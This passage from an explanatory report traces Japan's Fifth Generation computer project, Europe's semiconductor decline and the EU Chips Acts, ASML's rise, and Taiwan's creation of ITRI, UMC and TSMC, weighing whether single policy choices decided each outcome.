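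When the project ended, ICOT gave away its software, but the main programs ran only on its own machines. MITI therefore paid ¥1.3 billion a year for two more years to move the software to ordinary workstations and parallel computers that ran Unix, a widely available operating system. ICOT wrote KLIC, a system that translated KL1 programs into the common language C, so that each computer's own C compiler could turn them into code it could run.

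The workstation figures are Uchida's, and the others come from JIPDEC and the PIM leaflet:

| Machine | Type | Inferences per second, one processor |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | Special-purpose | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | Special-purpose | 330,000 |
| PIM/p | Special-purpose | 300,000–600,000 |
| Sun workstation with KLIC | Ordinary | 2 million |
| DEC workstation with KLIC | Ordinary | 3.7 million |

A DEC processor was therefore six to twelve times as fast as a PIM/p processor. About 40 DEC processors could have matched the full machine's measured speed if they lost no time communicating. The comparison somewhat favors DEC, because the KLIC figures are for a version that didn't have to coordinate with other processors. *Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994) also reports that ICOT more than doubled PIM/p's speed during the two extra years. But even if the PIM/p figures in the table predate all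 of that improvement, the DEC processor would still be at least three times as fast.

Chikayama's team also ran KLIC on PIM/p itself. To their surprise, it was about as fast on average as the original system, which used all the special features of the hardware. The main exception was switching processes that had to wait for data, which the original did much faster, but few programs did this often. Some of the special features hadn't helped at all. One way of reusing memory, for example, took more time than it saved.

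PIM's dedicated network between processors was probably more valuable. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, found that the speed of parallel KLIC depended entirely on the general-purpose message software it used. JIPDEC reports that 256 PIM processors proved certain theorems about 200 times as fast as one. A chip-wiring program ran only 16 times faster on 64 processors than on one, and even then it only matched a high-end general-purpose computer.

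Furukawa had expected ICOT's designs to keep improving, and forecast that by 2000 a board of ten processors would reach 20 million inferences a second, or 2 million each. A Sun workstation reached 2 million in 1993, though again without the overhead of parallel work. PIM/p's design called for about 17 million clock cycles a second, while DEC's new Alpha chips ran at around 150 million. DEC and Sun could spread the cost of designing and making faster chips over a large market, whereas ICOT was building prototypes. American makers of special computers for Lisp, the other main AI language, lost their market for much the same reason.

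The project also failed to produce applications that anyone wanted to buy. Feigenbaum and his colleagues blame this, and the use of a programming language outside the mainstream, for the computer makers' loss of interest. A MITI committee praised the research but concluded that companies wouldn't be able to commercialise it within a few years.

Meanwhile, AI researchers were moving away from hand-written rules. They turned to statistical methods, which estimate patterns from examples, and later to neural networks, in which a computer adjusts the strengths of connections between many simple units until the network gives good answers. ICOT's own protein researchers got some interesting results from a statistical method. Neural networks have dominated AI since about 2012, running on graphics chips that companies first developed for video games. ICOT was therefore right that AI would need massively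 parallel computers, but wrong about what they would compute and where the hardware would come from.

### What other governments did about it

Western governments together spent far more on their responses than Japan spent on the project. Britain's Alvey programme, the most direct imitation, ran for five years from 1983 and cost about £350 million, around £200 million of it from the government. The Japanese project cost about £208 million over eleven years, at JIPDEC's yearly exchange rates. In the United States, the defence department's research agency, DARPA, started Strategic Computing in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade, with goals such as a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots. The European Community's ESPRIT programme began in 1984 with a first phase of 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's unit of account, half of it from industry.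 American companies also formed a research consortium, MCC, in Texas.

Japan's announcement wasn't the only reason for these programmes. DARPA's managers, for example, had already wanted a large computing programme and found the Japanese project useful for persuading Congress. But Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed the announcement, and thinks many of them copied Japanese collaboration without understanding the conditions in which it had worked. Ray had helped evaluate Alvey. The evaluators found that it met technical targets and built closer ties between universities and companies, but British firms lost market share while it ran, and several major ones came partly or wholly under foreign ownership. In 1990 Fujitsu bought 80 percent of ICL, the British computer company.

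### The dispute over failure

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, predicted most of this in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), about a book that urged Americans to match the Japanese effort. He expected ICOT to build its parallel machines, which he considered straightforward engineering, but doubted that it would reach its larger goal of intelligent computing in ten years. He thought programs would need common sense, which required discoveries that nobody could schedule, and when he visited ICOT he found nobody working on the problem. He also mocked the idea that only one country's computer industry could survive.

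People who call the project a failure usually judge it by its commercial results. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness was never its goal and that it met its main objective, basic research for the benefit of the international community. Some evidence from the project's early years supports their view. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, told Creative Computing (1984) that individual companies could pursue short-term benefits without a national project.

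MITI probably did want commercial results from the project eventually, though it seems to have been willing to wait a decade for them. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, MITI started the project to boost Japan's computer industry. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), a critique of logic programming, goes further and says that MITI hoped to take over the computer industry and leapfrog the United States. Fuchi expected the real impact to be on personal computers. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) quotes his own account from about ten years earlier, which described the goal as systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade".

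The project has a better record as basic research. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, consider the spread of the knowledge it created to be its most important benefit. About 30 of the project's researchers had moved to major universities by 1993. Odagiri and colleagues also think a temporary institute was an effective way to bring researchers together in a country where people rarely changed employers, but they doubt that the project is a good model for future ones. One of the foreign evaluators, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, complained that MITI had organised basic research like industrial development, with milestones and hardware fixed long in advance. ICOT changed its programming language when Prolog proved unsuitable, but it never gave up the plan for special machines.

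In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Rick Stevens, who worked with ICOT from the American laboratory Argonne, thought that critics were confusing basic research with product development. A negative result is a good outcome for research, and ICOT had produced one by 1992. In his judgment, special hardware gave these programs no advantage over general-purpose hardware. By the same standard, the two years of work on KLIC were some of the most valuable of the project, because they quantified that result.

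Colin Garvey (2019) attributes much of the project's reputation to foreign alarm. He argues that ICOT planned no commercial products, but American computer experts presented it as a threat to the US economy, and governments funded their own projects in response. That explains why people expected an economic revolution from a project of this size, but the technical bet still failed by ICOT's own measurements.

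### The chip consortium that worked better

Much of the foreign alarm came from an earlier MITI project. From 1976 to 1980 the ministry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to develop the technology for very dense chips, known as very large-scale integration (VLSI). The project cost about ¥70 billion, and the government paid roughly ¥30 billion of that. Its annual public funding was about one and a half times that of the Fifth Generation project.

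The firms had an obvious target, since they expected IBM to use much denser memory chips in its next computers. They also knew how to measure progress and already had customers. A joint laboratory worked on tools and materials that all five needed, such as machines for drawing finer patterns on silicon, while the companies kept most product development to themselves. Ray notes that firms in MITI's research associations generally avoided sharing knowledge close to the market. The Fifth Generation project had no proven product to improve on and no companies risking their own money.

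Japanese firms then overtook their American rivals in memory chips, and Intel left the main memory business in 1985. It is less clear how much of this the consortium caused, because Japanese firms were already gaining ground before it finished and went on to invest heavily in new factories. Ray calls the extent of MITI's contribution debatable.

### What weakened Japan's chip and computer makers

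Japan's share of world chip sales, measured by company revenue, peaked well after the Fifth Generation project began. Japanese firms had about half of the market in 1988 and about a tenth in 2019. The peak was partly due to exchange rates, because the yen rose sharply after 1985 and increased the dollar value of everything Japanese firms sold at home. The stronger yen also made their exports less competitive.

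A popular explanation for the decline is Japan's 1986 semiconductor agreement with the United States. A glut had pushed memory prices down, and American firms accused Japanese ones of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. Under the agreement, the Japanese government monitored export prices to keep them above minimums that American officials calculated for each company. A side letter recorded the expectation that foreign firms' share of Japan's chip market would roughly double, to 20 percent, within five years. In 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan wasn't complying and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers.

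The agreement's effect on Japanese firms was mixed. Less price competition and a shortage in 1988 made memory expensive, and Japanese makers earned large profits. But high prices also helped new competitors, above all South Korea's Samsung, which became the largest maker of memory in the early 1990s. The agreement lapsed in 1996, but Japan's share of the chip market kept falling for more than two decades. The agreement may have sped up the loss of the memory business, but it can't explain most of the later decline.

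Memory was also a risky product to depend on. Chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so prices collapse whenever the industry builds too many factories. The firms that keep investing through the slump come out ahead. Prices fell by more than 70 percent in 1996. Japanese makers had designed their chips for mainframes and telephone equipment, whose buyers wanted chips that lasted for decades, and were slow to make cheaper versions for personal computers. Most left the business, and the remaining specialist, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012.

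The personal computer moved profits to Intel and Microsoft, whose processors and Windows software became the standard, while firms that assembled the machines earned little. In Japan, NEC's PC-98 computers had most of the market in the 1980s but weren't fully compatible with the IBM design that the rest of the world was adopting. This is close to the trap in Arthur's model for a country that settles on a smaller network. Japan's home market was large enough to keep the PC-98 profitable for years, partly because standard PCs handled Japanese text badly. IBM's Japanese subsidiary solved that problem in software in 1990. Cheap American machines followed, and NEC adopted the common design in 1997.

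Japan's chipmakers were also poorly placed to compete with foundries, which make chips for other companies. Japan's chipmakers were divisions of electronics companies and mostly designed and made chips for their parents' products. After Taiwan's TSMC opened in 1987, American designers could get their chips made without owning a factory, and TSMC could fill its plants with orders from many customers. The cost of an advanced factory rose from a few hundred million dollars to several billion, too much for a company that mainly supplied itself. Japanese firms stopped developing their own advanced processor-type chips at around the 40-nanometre generation, a gap that the state-backed firm Rapidus is now trying to close. Japan remained strong in flash memory, image sensors, and chipmaking machines and materials, so its standing fell much less on some measures than on revenue.

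### Did any of these choices decide the outcome?

The Fifth Generation project passes only the first of the four checks for a decisive choice. MITI had a real alternative, which was to do the same research on ordinary computers. Sten-Åke Tärnlund, in the broadly favourable *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, thought that several of the interesting results could have been obtained with more commercial hardware and software. This would have been harder to see in 1982, when American firms were also building special machines for AI.

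The project fails the second and third checks because Japan's chip sales kept gaining on those of its rivals for six years after the project began, and the later decline has better explanations. A project this cheap could hardly have starved the industry of money. Its effect on Japanese software is harder to measure. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Philip Treleaven claims that the launch pushed companies to move major resources into software, and that they overtook the Europeans in the 1980s as a result. But he had worked at ICOT and offers little evidence that the project was the cause.

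The project fails the fourth check most clearly. MITI cut the staff by more than four-fifths in about two years and moved the main software to Unix machines for ¥2.6 billion, about 5 percent of what it had already spent. Japan could then take up other kinds of AI, and MITI's next large computing programme included neural networks.

The 1986 agreement comes closer to being decisive. Japan's share of chip revenue began to fall soon after it, but refusing to sign wasn't a very attractive alternative, because it would probably have led to American duties on Japanese chips. The agreement was also temporary. The failure to build independent foundries lasted much longer, but it came from repeated choices by several firms rather than a single decision by a ministry or company. Each time these firms planned a new factory for their own products, changing course became more expensive.

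## Did Europe lose its place in chipmaking through one decision?

Europe's share of world chip production fell far less between 1990 and 2020 than is often claimed. The usual figures are 44 percent in 1990 and only about 9 percent in 2020, an even steeper fall than Japan's, but the 44 percent is badly misleading. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, used almost exactly these figures in the Financial Times while Intel was seeking subsidies for new European plants.

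### Where the 44 percent comes from

Paul van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, concluded in *Europe's glorious semiconductor past doesn't exist* that Europe's terrible decline never happened. He traced the figure to *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. The report studies the case for American subsidies and includes Europe mainly for comparison.

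The problem is that the chart leaves out every plant that used wafers less than 200 millimetres across, according to a note under it. Wafers are the round slices of silicon on which chips are made. In 1990 the 200-millimetre wafer was new and most of the world's plants still used smaller ones, so the chart seems to compare only a handful of early plants. Europe has 44 percent of them, the United States 37 and Japan 19. These shares add up to 100 and leave nothing for South Korea or Taiwan, though South Korea's Samsung was already a large maker of memory chips.

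Even by the chart's figures, Europe's chipmaking capacity grew about fivefold from 1990 to 2020. Its share of world capacity fell from 44 percent to 9 percent, but Varas and colleagues put world growth at 11.4 percent a year, which multiplies total capacity by about 25 over the period.

### Three measures of Europe's share

Gelsinger called the numbers Europe's share of the semiconductor market, but the chart shows factory capacity. Europe's share can be measured by where the factories are, where the firms that own them have their headquarters, or where the buyers are, and these measures are easy to confuse. The table gives Europe's percentage of the world total on each, and adds what European firms invested.

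| Europe's share of the world total (%) | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | About 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of plants in Europe, larger wafers only | 44 | 24 | 13 | 9 |
| Chip sales of firms based in Europe | 9 | – | – | 6 |
| Chips sold to buyers in Europe | – | 21 | 13 | 9 |
| Capital spending of chip firms based in Europe | 8 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

No reliable figure seems to exist for Europe's true share of chip factories in 1990. It was probably between 10 and 20 percent, since European firms had about a tenth of world sales and several American and Japanese firms also had plants in Europe. The industry's capacity data are better for recent years. Evertiq, an electronics news site, puts the EU's share of world capacity at just under 10 percent in 2015, and eeNews Europe's *Europe down to 7.2% of global chip production* reports a fall from 9.4 to 7.2 percent in the five years to 2020. Europe's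 capacity was still growing, but more slowly than Asia's. It rose 63 percent between 2012 and 2022, according to *The EU's strategy for microchips*, special report 12/2025 of the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending.

The ownership figures, which van Gerven (2022) took from the research firm IC Insights, show a modest decline in European-owned firms' share of the market, from 9 percent in 1990 to 6 percent in 2021. Japanese firms fell from almost half of the market to the same 6 percent. Another research firm, Dataquest, put the European-owned share at 9.5 percent in 1989 and 10.5 percent in 1990, which it said was the first gain since 1978 (*Preliminary 1990 European Semiconductor Market Share Estimates*). So European firms already had a small share, which had not grown for more than a decade, when the supposed collapse began.

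Chip sales to buyers in Europe fell by more than half between 2000 and 2020, according to the industry's trade statistics. These sales are counted where companies put chips into finished goods, so they fell as the assembly of computers and phones moved to Asia. They reflect the home market available to Europe's chipmakers, but are little evidence of how good those chipmakers were.

### Mega, JESSI and the memory business

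Western Europe already trailed the United States and Japan in making and using integrated circuits in 1982, according to OECD figures in an essay by Phenomenal World (2023). European electronics firms feared they would end up buying essential parts from Japanese competitors that also sold televisions and computers. In 1984 Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands started the Mega project, with subsidies from both governments. Siemens was to develop the cheap memory chips that computers use in bulk, storing first one million bits and then four million. Philips worked on a faster, more expensive kind.

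Memory chips were the obvious place to start. They sold in huge numbers, so a factory could gain experience and cut its unit costs quickly, and engineers could then use the same manufacturing methods for other chips. Siemens was too far behind to develop a one-megabit chip alone, so it bought a licence for Toshiba's. It was making four-megabit chips of its own design around 1990, not long after the Japanese leaders.

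A larger programme, the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI), followed in 1989. It brought in the Franco-Italian firm SGS-Thomson, now STMicroelectronics, and planned to spend about 3.8 billion ECU over eight years. It aimed to develop every kind of advanced chip with details of 0.5 and then 0.3 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). It had separate programmes for manufacturing technology, chips for particular applications, equipment and materials, and long-term research.

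The partners soon separated. In 1990 Philips lost more than 4 billion guilders, started cutting tens of thousands of jobs, and gave up its memory chips. It could hardly have justified years of further losses in a business where it had no customers yet. Siemens looked for partners with more money and experience, and developed its next generations of memory chips with IBM and later Toshiba. JESSI's attempt to keep the programme European also caused trouble, because its members shut ICL out of some projects after Fujitsu took over the company.

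Siemens stayed in memory much longer than Philips. It built large plants in Dresden and in North Tyneside, England. The North Tyneside plant opened in 1997 and closed the next year, after the price crash that also ruined most of Japan's memory makers. Siemens spun off its chip business as Infineon in 1999, and Infineon moved its memory business into a new company, Qimonda, in 2006. Qimonda was one of the world's largest memory makers. When prices collapsed again, the state of Saxony, Infineon and a Portuguese bank put together about €325 million to save it, but it filed for insolvency in January 2009. By then Infineon was in serious financial trouble and couldn't keep paying for a subsidiary that lost money on every chip.

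Europe did not abandon memory chips when Philips pulled out in 1990, because Siemens and its successors spent a quarter of a century in the business. Staying in turned out badly for Siemens, which needs explaining if leaving was Philips's fatal mistake.

### Leaving the leading edge

European firms later retreated from the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in phones and computers. Their share of the industry's investment rose through the 1990s and then fell from 11 percent in 2000 to 4 percent in 2010. From 2002 STMicroelectronics, Philips and the American firm Motorola shared the cost of an advanced plant at Crolles, near Grenoble. At the end of 2007 the former Philips and Motorola chip divisions, by then called NXP and Freescale, both left. NXP had new private-equity owners and a lot of debt, and turned to TSMC to make its advanced chips. Infineon made a similar choice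 at about the same time and stopped planning its own plants for the most advanced logic chips.

These firms had good reasons not to build a plant for the latest generation of chips. Such a plant cost around $3 billion, about half a year's sales for NXP, and would be out of date in a few years. Their best customers for these chips were European phone makers, which were about to lose most of their market. Like Japan's chipmakers, the European firms would have had to fill the plant mostly with their own products.

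Cars and industrial machines were a better business for Europe's chipmakers. Chips that switch large currents have to withstand high voltages, and making them smaller brings little benefit. Car makers want parts that will work and remain available for fifteen years, and they rarely change suppliers after testing a part. An old factory that has already earned back its cost can make such chips very profitably. Infineon is now the largest supplier of chips to the car industry, and NXP and STMicroelectronics are also among the leaders.

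European demand is still mostly for older generations of chip. When the EU surveyed 43 companies in 2022, most of the chips they expected to need were of the 65–90 nanometre generations, which date from the 2000s. The European Court of Auditors points out that the shortages during the pandemic weren't mainly of cutting-edge chips. The German think tank interface argued in *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe* (2021) that a leading-edge plant in Europe would lack local customers, because few European companies design chips for the finest processes.

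Specialising also left European firms strong in products whose market grows steadily, while AI chips and the memory used with them now drive the industry. The European Parliament's briefing *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites a forecast that the world market will grow 90 percent in 2026, to $1.51 trillion. If European firms increased their sales by 20 percent that year, which would be very good for car chips, a 6 percent share would drop below 4 percent. The choices of the 2000s explain why the boom mostly happened elsewhere, and it would be odd to blame that drop on poor management in 2026.

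Europe never entirely lost leading-edge chipmaking. The auditors wrote that the EU could not make chips below 22 nanometres in 2020, but Intel disputed this. Its plant in Leixlip, Ireland, was already producing at 14 nanometres in 2014, and a newer one there makes its Intel 4 and Intel 3 generations, which were the company's most advanced when production began. Intel is American, though, so the technology and profits belong to a firm outside Europe.

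### How ASML became the only maker of its machines

During the same years the Dutch company ASML gained control of lithography, a step that no advanced chip factory can do without. Lithography machines print circuit patterns by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous kind, and only ASML sells them.

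ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. Philips had developed a lithography machine in its laboratories but had found hardly any outside buyers and wanted to get rid of the business. The new firm started in temporary buildings next to a Philips site in Eindhoven. ASM International could no longer afford to fund it and left in 1988, but Philips kept it going. Dutch and European programmes, including JESSI, paid for some of its research.

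At that time Japan's Nikon and Canon dominated the market. ASML couldn't afford to make everything itself, so it bought the most difficult parts from specialists, including lenses from Zeiss in Germany, and concentrated on designing and assembling its machines. Engineers could quickly replace the machines' modules in a customer's factory, which mattered because an idle machine costs a chipmaker a lot of money. The PAS 5500, introduced in 1991, won large orders from American and Asian chipmakers. Luc Van den Hove, then head of the Belgian research centre imec, said ASML depended on German optics and imec's research, according to ITMania's *Industria europeană a cipurilor trebuie să-și extindă furnizorii*.

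The EUV technology came largely from the United States. In 1997 Intel organised a consortium to fund work on it at American national laboratories. ASML joined two years later, while Nikon stayed outside. The engineering then took almost two decades. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machines use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, a laser from the German firm Trumpf hits 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together bought 23 percent of ASML and contributed €1.38 billion to its research, because they needed the machines and no other company was close to making them. ASML bought Cymer, the Californian maker of the light source, in 2013. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV around 2019.

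Nobody in 1984 could have picked ASML as Europe's future success, and governments were betting mainly on memory chips. But the two were connected. Philips had built lithography machines because it made chips, and the research programmes that failed to produce a leading European memory maker helped pay for chipmaking equipment. ASML's sales reached €28.3 billion in 2024, nearly twice Infineon's. The chip shares in the table exclude these sales because ASML makes no chips. Its monopoly on EUV machines hasn't brought chip factories to Europe, because it sells most of them to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

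### The 2023 Chips Act as a test of reversal

Europe has twice tried to win back chip production, and the old choices have proved hard to undo. The European Commission's 2013 strategy aimed to double EU output within a decade, to roughly match the EU's share of the world economy. An industry group estimated that this would take over €200 billion, including €50–60 billion of public money. EU and national budgets provided €8.9 billion, though the group had expected most of the rest to come from loans. Europe's share of world chip production kept falling.

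The second attempt was the Chips Act, which came into force in September 2023 after the pandemic chip shortages. The EU aimed to make 20 percent of the world's advanced and energy-efficient chips, by value, in 2030. The law made it easier for governments to subsidise factories of a kind Europe didn't yet have, and funded pilot lines where firms could try out new processes before mass production. Announced funding came to at least €86 billion, about half of it public. The Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion and had no power to coordinate how national governments spent their own money.

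In 2025 the auditors judged that the Act was very unlikely to reach its target. They cited the Commission's own forecast of 11.7 percent in 2030, up from 9.8 percent in 2022, a starting point that EUbusiness reports. Most of the disappointment follows from the sums involved:

| Spending | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act, public and private | €86 billion | 2022–2030 | about €10 billion |
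| Top chipmakers worldwide | €405 billion | 2020–2023 | about €101 billion |
| TSMC, Samsung and Intel alone | about €243 billion | 2020–2023 | about €61 billion |

The three largest spenders would use up the whole €86 billion Chips Act budget in about 17 months. ASML had warned of this in 2022, estimating that the EU would have to invest $66 billion (€63 billion at the auditors' exchange rate) just to keep an 8 percent share of production, and $264 billion (€251 billion) to reach its goal (Fortune, 2022). If share rises in proportion to spending between those two amounts, €86 billion would raise it by about one and a half percentage points, close to the official forecast.

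A defect in the target also affects how to read any result. The EU was subsidising factories, but the 10 percent baseline counted the worldwide revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, across the whole supply chain, including designers and equipment makers. The European Commission still uses this measure in *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), where a footnote shows that it is the basis for saying the EU produces less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. On this measure, every machine that ASML sells to Taiwan raises Europe's share, while chips from an Intel plant in Germany wouldn't count, because Intel is American.

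Intel's German plant was supposed to be the centrepiece. In 2022 the company chose Magdeburg for two advanced factories, and in 2023 it agreed with the German government on an investment of about €30 billion, a third of it in subsidies. In September 2024 Intel, which was losing billions and had too few customers for its foundry business, postponed the project by about two years. In July 2025 it cancelled Magdeburg and a related plant in Poland. The auditors had counted 13 planned or approved factories of the new subsidised kind, and the only two for cutting-edge chips were those Intel had put on hold. Heise's *European chip production* calculated that more than a third of the planned investment might disappear without Intel.

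Other projects went ahead, including a €10 billion plant in Dresden led by TSMC. The Commission counts over €52 billion of public and private commitments to production under the Act. But these factories mostly make the older kinds of chip that European industry already buys. The auditors cite industry forecasts that the EU will receive €147 billion of the €2,162 billion that chipmakers invest worldwide by 2032, or about 7 percent. Those forecasts were made before Intel withdrew. Europe can't gain much share of capacity if its share of new investment is no larger than its share of existing plants.

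### The second Chips Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0. In its evaluation of the first Act, the Commission praised the pilot lines but admitted that Europe still depended on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and that losing big projects had left it no more sovereign. The Commission now pays more attention to customers. Public buyers could consider security of supply as well as price when they buy equipment containing chips for critical infrastructure, and new European AI data centres should bring orders for advanced chips. Governments could subsidise chip design, materials, manufacturing equipment and packaging on the same terms as factories. The Commission could also invest directly in large cross-border projects, as van Gerven (2026) reports in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*.

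The proposal still includes a leading-edge factory, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) describes a €30 billion factory making 3-nanometre chips, a generation TSMC and Samsung first produced in 2022. The proposal aims for €120 billion of public and private investment by 2035, which is three or four years of investment by TSMC alone at its 2025 rate of about $40 billion.

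The Commission has not said how much of this will be EU money, because governments are still negotiating the EU budget for 2028–34 (Science|Business, *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*). A review by the European Parliament's research service (2026) found that the study behind the proposal lacked operational objectives, a criticism similar to the auditors' complaint about the first Act. On 4 December 2026 the Commission was still urging the Parliament and the national governments to agree on the text quickly. The EU institutions hope to adopt it by mid-2027.

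### Does any single choice pass the four checks?

No single European decision passes all four, partly because nobody could decide for Europe as a whole. Two companies and two governments made the decisions on the Mega project, and company boards made the later decisions to exit.

Europe had real alternatives. Philips could have stayed in memory, and NXP could have stayed at Crolles. The strongest alternative was probably a European foundry open to all designers, which nobody tried on a large scale while TSMC was still small. It would have required a company to give up its own products or a government to wait a decade for a return.

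The clearest break in the trend came in the 2000s, not when Philips left the memory business in 1990. European firms had been losing ground or standing still since 1978, but they gained in 1990, and their share of world investment rose for another ten years. That share then fell by almost two-thirds in the 2000s, which coincided with decisions by several firms within a few years of each other.

Those decisions explain part of the decline, but regions that chose differently lost ground too. Japan's firms put far more money into memory than Europe's and lost far more of the market. American firms kept about half of world chip sales, but the United States' share of factory capacity fell from 19 percent in 2000 to 12 percent in 2020, according to a chart by Varas and colleagues. Grants and tax breaks from Asian governments made new plants much cheaper to build and run there. Europe's choices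 probably had more effect on whether it had a leading-edge chipmaker of its own than on where the factories were.

The case for lock-in is strongest when it comes to reversing the loss. LSE's *Europe's call for semiconductor factories* (2021) remarks that it is much easier for Europe to have a chip industry if it starts with one, and ASML's estimate gives a rough idea of what a reversal would cost.

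### How small decisions can add up

Several reasonable decisions can shut a region out of chipmaking as firmly as one bad one. Suppose three firms share a plant that costs €1.5 billion a year to keep up to date. Before counting upkeep, using the plant saves each firm €600 million a year compared with buying chips from a foundry. Each pays €500 million for upkeep, so each gains €100 million by staying. Then one firm loses its phone business and leaves. The other two would now have to pay €750 million each to save €600 million, so they leave too, and the plant closes or falls behind even though two of the three firms wanted it to continue.

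A subsidy of €300 million a year would have kept those two in the plant. Bringing them back after they leave would cost much more, because by then engineers have moved away, suppliers have closed their local offices and the foundry has gained experience from the extra orders. The departures at Crolles roughly followed this pattern, although STMicroelectronics stayed and kept making less advanced chips there. American chipmakers surveyed by Varas and colleagues named the benefits of building near existing plants as one of the most important factors in choosing a location, so each departure raises costs for the companies that remain.

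This is the increasing-returns mechanism from Arthur's model, with firms leaving one by one. It also explains how the loss could happen without anyone passing up a profit. In the example, the two remaining firms would gain nothing by paying for the plant themselves, and the benefits to suppliers, universities and later start-ups would not add to their profits. A government could have paid, but in the mid-2000s European governments saw a healthy car-chip industry and cheap supplies from Taiwan.

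Europe's way back is for several customers to commit to a factory together. TSMC owns 70 percent of the Dresden plant, while Infineon, NXP and the car-parts maker Bosch own 10 percent each and will buy much of the output. That arrangement suits chips that European firms already design in quantity. To make leading-edge chips, Europe would have to attract customers as well as a factory, and the failure at Magdeburg suggests that a €10 billion subsidy isn't enough to do both.

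## Which national bets on chips and phone standards paid off?

People often contrast three successes with the Soviet, Japanese and European disappointments. They are Taiwan's chip foundry TSMC, South Korea's memory chips, and GSM, the digital phone standard that European countries agreed on in 1987. TSMC, which now leads the world in chip manufacturing and owns most of the new Dresden plant, opened that same year as a Taiwanese government project. Philips helped to found it and was its main foreign investor, three years before giving up its own memory chips.

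### Taiwan buys an old chip process

In the early 1970s Taiwan's chip industry consisted of foreign companies' assembly plants and one small local transistor maker. Y. S. Sun, the economics minister, founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to find foreign technology and pass it on to local firms. His plan for chips grew out of talks with Pan Wen-yuan, an expatriate engineer at the American electronics company RCA, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*.

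According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), some Taiwanese officials and Chinese-American engineers wanted the government to create good conditions for innovation and stay out of manufacturing. But Sun's advisers insisted on a factory that would make saleable chips. The government asked 14 American companies for a licence, and RCA offered the best terms, according to DIGITIMES. ITRI signed with RCA on 5 March 1976, as part of a four-year project that cost $10 million (IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*).

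RCA's process made circuit features about 7 microns wide and was already out of date, but thoroughly tested. It used CMOS, a low-power way of building circuits that had only about a tenth of the market. Most of the industry preferred NMOS, which was faster but used more power. CMOS's share later rose to about half because its low power and low cost suited personal computers. Nobody in Taiwan could have been sure of that in 1976, and Ding-Yuan Yang, who led the trainees, later thanked heaven for it.

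RCA trained 37 people from Taiwan in purchasing, accounting and quality control as well as engineering. ITRI then opened a demonstration factory in 1977. RCA had guaranteed that at least 17 percent of the factory's chips would work, and 70 to 80 percent did. Robert Tsao, one of the trainees, credited new equipment and a team that included several people with Princeton doctorates, whose talents he thought were almost wasted on factory work.

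Private investors still considered chips too risky, so in 1980 the government set up United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), took 44 percent of the shares and gave it 31 of ITRI's staff. ITRI also found UMC's first customer, a watchmaker. The RCA licence gave Taiwan trained people and one modest company. But Morris Chang, an executive at Texas Instruments who later founded TSMC, thought that Taiwan fell further behind the leading American firms after the deal, because ITRI had no volume sales to learn from.

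### A factory with no products of its own

By the mid-1980s Taiwan had small chip designers but too few factories to make their chips. The premier, Yu Kuo-hwa, recruited Chang to run ITRI and turn its research into businesses. Carver Mead, an American computer scientist, had argued that a factory could make chips for many designers the way a printer makes books for many authors. People at ITRI were enthusiastic about the idea, but most of the industry thought a company built on it would lose money.

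Before TSMC, designers could buy time in other companies' factories. But according to the Chip History Center's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry*, these suppliers were also competitors and offered the service only to fill spare capacity. A designer had to show its product to a rival, and could expect to lose its place when the rival's own sales picked up. TSMC promised never to compete with its customers, telling them in an early sales presentation, since published by Cadence, "We can have no designs or products of our own". Chang also saw manufacturing as the safest part of the business, because Taiwan owned few patents and most patent disputes were about circuit designs.

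A foundry can also keep its machines busier. Suppose a chip firm needs 1,000 wafers a month on average, but its orders typically vary by 300 either way. To cover a typical good month, it has to build 30 percent more capacity than its average need. If ten such firms share a foundry and their orders vary independently, total orders typically vary by only about 950 around an average of 10,000, so the foundry needs less than 10 percent extra. The benefit shrinks in a general slump, when all ten firms cut their orders at once, but in ordinary years it's large because the machines are so expensive.

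The state took on most of TSMC's early risk. TechInsights puts the first funding round at $48 million, with 48.3 percent from a government fund and 27.5 percent from Philips. Most of the remaining investors were Taiwanese companies that the government had pressed to take part. Two further rounds in 1988 raised the total to $282 million. The National Academies give lower shares, 40 percent for the government and 26.6 percent for Philips. ITRI also built a second demonstration factory, which Tsao said cost about $100 million, and leased it to TSMC so cheaply that he called the first three and a half years free. Tsao ran TSMC's rival UMC by then and had some reason to stress how much help TSMC had received.

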